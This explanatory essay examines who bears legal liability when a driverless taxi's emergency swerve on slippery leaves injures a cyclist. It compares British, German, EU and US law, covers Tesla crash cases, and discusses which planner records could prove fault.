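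If the leaves had covered both lanes, the car would have hit the child at 12.4 m/s (45 km/h) even under full braking, instead of at the low speed that makes braking look like the better choice. A court would therefore need to know the grip in each lane and the friction that the planner assumed.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the injured person. The cyclist doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the car's maker.

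The rule has not yet applied to any car, because the 2018 Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as automated, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that the list was still empty. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a fuller system of authorisation, in which the government judges cars against a statement of safety principles. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), these principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles are still in draft. Consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

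The human standard is hard to apply to a manoeuvre that no ordinary driver could perform. A person who took 0.75 seconds to respond and then braked at the car's limit would have hit the child at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). A driverless car that only brakes is far better for the child than a careful human driver, and one that swerves is better still. But the swerve is worse for the cyclist, because a careful human would have stayed in the outer lane. Comparing the car with a human therefore doesn't settle which manoeuvre it should have chosen.

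The standard is more useful for judging what came before the swerve. Careful drivers know that wet leaves are slippery and don't need racing skills to avoid relying on grip there. A court or regulator could reasonably expect a planner to avoid relying on it too, even if no human could have carried out its plan.

The draft principles, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out, could support either side:

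- A car should "maintain control over the vehicle at all times", including during unexpected events. The taxi did not.
- It should adapt to road conditions and keep safe margins. A plan that uses all the grip of a dry road leaves no margin.
- It should take timely action to avoid or minimise harm. This favours a planner that looks for a way round the child.
- It should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Planners that regularly swerved away from pedestrians and towards cyclists might do so, even if total injuries fell.

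A vehicle designed without the swerve could probably still be authorised. The Department proposes the standard of careful and competent drivers rather than a higher one, partly because nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. Members of the public and others who responded to its earlier call for evidence associated careful driving with smoothness and avoiding harsh braking and cornering.

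A claim that the car was defective would depend on a different test. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Few people now expect a taxi to swerve at its handling limit, but if most driverless cars could do it reliably, a court might decide that buyers and bystanders were entitled to expect it. Under the Act, though, a product isn't proved defective just because a safer one appears later.

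### Germany: the keeper pays, whoever was at fault

German law makes the keeper of a car, the person or company that runs it, liable for injuries its operation causes, even without fault. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, explains that only force majeure excuses the keeper, and that a fault in the automation normally doesn't count. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the limit on compensation for personal injury is €10 million, double the usual amount.

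Each driverless car in Germany also has a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off remotely. The supervisor is liable only for negligence. Since the swerve lasts about a second, a supervisor could hardly have prevented this crash.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also covers unavoidable harm. The car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce damage and to put human life above property. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The government bill that introduced the rule, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), lists age, sex and physical or mental condition as examples.

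A planner that gave a child's life a higher value than an adult cyclist's would therefore be illegal. A planner could presumably still choose a slow impact over a fast one, because speed is not a personal characteristic. But the same impact may injure a child more severely than an adult, so an accurate injury model would reintroduce age as a factor. The bill doesn't resolve this. The government wrote a general rule because it thought no list of individual dilemmas could be complete.

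The rule may not apply to the invented crash, because the planner had computed a path around the child with no predicted collision. A better planner would have allowed for some chance of sliding into the cyclist. The rule contains no threshold, so it is unclear how large that chance must be before the choice becomes one between two endangered people.

If the car had no swerve function and hit the child at 15 km/h, the keeper's insurer would pay the child instead. A child running into the road is an ordinary traffic risk, not force majeure, and German law doesn't reduce compensation for children under ten because their own carelessness contributed to a car accident. Whether the lack of a swerve function was a defect would matter mainly to the insurer, which could try to recover the money from the maker.

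The insurer would have a respectable argument, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a 2009 decision about airbags that makers must take the reasonable safety measures that the latest science and technology allow, and that following industry custom is not enough. A maker could answer that a manoeuvre tested on closed tracks isn't yet suitable for a street with cyclists. The requirement to design cars to avoid harm helps the insurer a little, but it doesn't prescribe any particular manoeuvre.

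The research service reports that, in practice, such claims against makers often fail because insurers can't prove a specific fault in complex software and have limited access to its data.

### The European Union: new rules for claims against makers

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, should make such claims easier. It governs what an injured person, or an insurer that has taken over their claim, can recover from a maker, and it leaves the keeper's liability in place. The directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December 2026, but a correction, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026), changed this to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. A taxi already in service by then stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2027, although a large enough software update might make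 it count as a new product.

The directive expressly defines software as a product. Lawyers disagreed about this under the old rules, so makers could argue that software was not a product. The supplier of a separate planning program could now be liable as well as the car's maker.

Courts will also be able to order a maker to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts can require this evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so a maker may have to organise its data before handing it over. The cyclist could do little with raw planner output without an explanation of which plan the car chose and why.

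A court can presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The slide may not count as an obvious malfunction, because the software could have worked as its designers intended. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and this would probably help the cyclist more. The cyclist must still show that a defect is likely, and the maker can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that no sensor could have detected the leaves.

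The maker might also use the development-risk defence, often called the state-of-the-art defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. That would be hard here, because Subosits and Gerdes had already warned in 2019 against assuming too much friction. The defence covers only dangers that nobody could have discovered, so it doesn't help a maker that knew of the danger but had no good way to measure friction.

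The directive is less helpful to a child hit by a car whose software lacks the swerve. As in Britain, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A maker can be liable for failing to supply software updates needed to keep a car safe, but a new emergency manoeuvre looks more like an improvement than maintenance. The child's claim would be stronger if the maker had already developed and tested the swerve, then left it out to save money or sold it only as an extra.

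A cyclist's rights will also depend on the country. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and until a state does so, a private person generally can't rely on it directly against a company. In August, Reed Smith found the 27 states at very different stages:

| Progress by August 2026 | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National law complete | 3 | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
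| Draft law prepared | 12 | Germany, Netherlands, Italy |
| First steps, no published draft | 7 | France, Austria, Ireland |
| No known public progress | 5 | Spain, Portugal, Greece |

Germany's parliament gave its bill a first reading on 4 March, and the law is planned to take effect on 9 December (A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026)). The national laws will also differ. Finland excludes the development-risk defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to presume a defect in complex cases, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

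### The United States: a jury compares designs

American liability law varies by state and usually requires the injured person to prove more. The cyclist could claim that the taxi's operator was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that the car's design was defective. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts consider whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost.

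The cyclist's lawyers could propose the same planner with a lower friction value near the kerb, which would have made the car brake instead of swerve. They wouldn't have to argue that driverless cars should never swerve. If they ran this version on the recorded scene and the simulated car hit the child at 15 km/h, the jury would have to weigh a probable bruise or fracture against the cyclist's injuries. Courts judge a design by more than one crash, so the maker could reply that the lower value would also prevent swerves that save lives.

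If the car was not designed to swerve, the child's lawyers would need an alternative design that does. They could point to Stanford's tests on a real car, but that car's software was given the obstacle's exact position. They could also cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm after sailing without working radios. The court held that an entire industry can be negligent if it is too slow to adopt a useful device. But a swerve, unlike a radio, can injure a cyclist, so the comparison works only if swerving has been shown to save more people than it hurts.

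The main decided case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned driver assistance, not a driverless car. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. While he reached for a dropped phone, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

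In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of covering a loss. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

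Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in the summer of 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury held the driver mainly responsible and that the punitive award has no legal basis. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the two sums above, that cap would be about $128 million.

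The objection most relevant to emergency swerves comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) opposes any duty for carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the appeals court broadly agreed, a child injured by a car without a limit swerve would have a much weaker claim in that court's region. If the court upheld the verdict, the case would still support such a claim only indirectly, because the jury was judging a system that relied on an attentive driver. It assigned that driver two thirds of the blame, whereas a fully driverless taxi has no driver to share it.

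### Who was driving in the Texas crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told investigators that he last remembered using Full Self-Driving on a highway before he passed out, according to ABC11's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

The car's data differed from the driver's account. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone. According to court records cited by ABC11, nobody pressed the brake and investigators found no mechanical fault. Without the data, a jury would have had to weigh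 the driver's memory against Tesla's denial.

The driver now faces a manslaughter charge, but the woman's family is still suing both the driver and Tesla, and claims that the company was at least partly responsible (ABC7 Chicago's *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company* (2026)). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Tesla also argued in the *Benavides* trial that the driver's foot on the accelerator had overridden its system, but the jury still assigned the company a third of the responsibility. Even if a log shows who was controlling the speed, a jury may still consider whether the car should have allowed it.

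In Britain, the insurer's special liability applies only while the car is driving itself, so if the same log showed an override, the family would have to bring an ordinary claim against the driver, which the driver's insurance would normally cover. In Germany, the keeper's insurer would pay with or without an override, and the log would affect only who reimburses that insurer.

### What a planner's records would prove

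In the invented crash, the software was undoubtedly driving, so the dispute would be about why it swerved. Four kinds of record could help answer that.

| Record | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Friction estimate, with its uncertainty | Whether the planner allowed for less grip near the kerb | Whether a better estimate was possible |
| Rejected trajectories and their scores | Whether the planner considered full braking, and why it lost | That a manoeuvre missing from the planner would have worked |
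| Cost weights | Which trade-offs the engineers had fixed in advance | Whether those trade-offs were reasonable |
| Measured accelerations | How much grip the tyres found | How much grip the planner assumed |

Suppose the child has a 5 per cent chance of serious injury if hit at 15 km/h, and the cyclist has a 50 per cent chance if hit by the sliding car. Swerving then reduces the expected number of serious injuries only if the chance of hitting the cyclist is below 10 per cent. If the records show that the planner estimated this chance at 1 per cent, swerving was a sensible choice and the fault lies in the friction estimate. If they show an estimate of 20 per cent, the planner had enough information to select braking, and the fault lies in how it scored the two options.

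The cost weights could explain such a score. Many planners give every collision the same very large penalty, whatever its speed. When braking is certain to hit the child, such a planner would swerve even if swerving had a 90 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist. That would give the cyclist's lawyers strong evidence of a design defect, because it would affect every car with the same software. The maker might answer, as Shashua does, that a car can't reliably judge how severe a crash will be.

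Records of rejected trajectories are more useful to the cyclist than to a child hit by a car that couldn't make the swerve. A planner that can't swerve at the car's handling limit never generates such a plan, so its records won't show that it rejected one. The child's lawyers would have to run a different planner on the recorded scene, then persuade the court that this planner would have worked with the sensors and computer the car had at the time.

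The evidence available after a crash also depends on the kind of planner. TUM's race car scored a list of candidate plans, which an expert could read. An optimiser like Subosits and Gerdes's returns a single plan, but a record of how far that plan exceeded the friction limit would show whether it needed more grip than the car had estimated. The AutoRally car simulated 48,000 short drives per second, too many to keep for long. Its operator could instead store the sensor data, the software version and the starting point of the random number generator, and recreate the drives after a crash.

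German law already requires some records. Under the 2021 bill, the keeper must store data during accidents and evasive manoeuvres, including the car's speed, its lengthwise and sideways acceleration, the weather and the software version. A later version in Bundesrat (2021) also requires makers to equip cars so that keepers can do this. From the accelerations, an expert could work out that the grip on the leaves allowed only about 4.9 m/s². But the list doesn't include the planner's friction estimate, rejected trajectories or cost weights, so the expert could prove that the road was slippery but not what the software had assumed. Britain's draft safety principles leave out explainability, which the Department for Transport wants to deal with elsewhere.

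The EU directive gives makers a reason to produce the records they have, but it can't recover an estimate that the car never saved. A maker that stored very little might avoid the presumption of a defect that applies when evidence is withheld. But a court could still presume a defect if it decided that the missing data had made one excessively difficult to prove.
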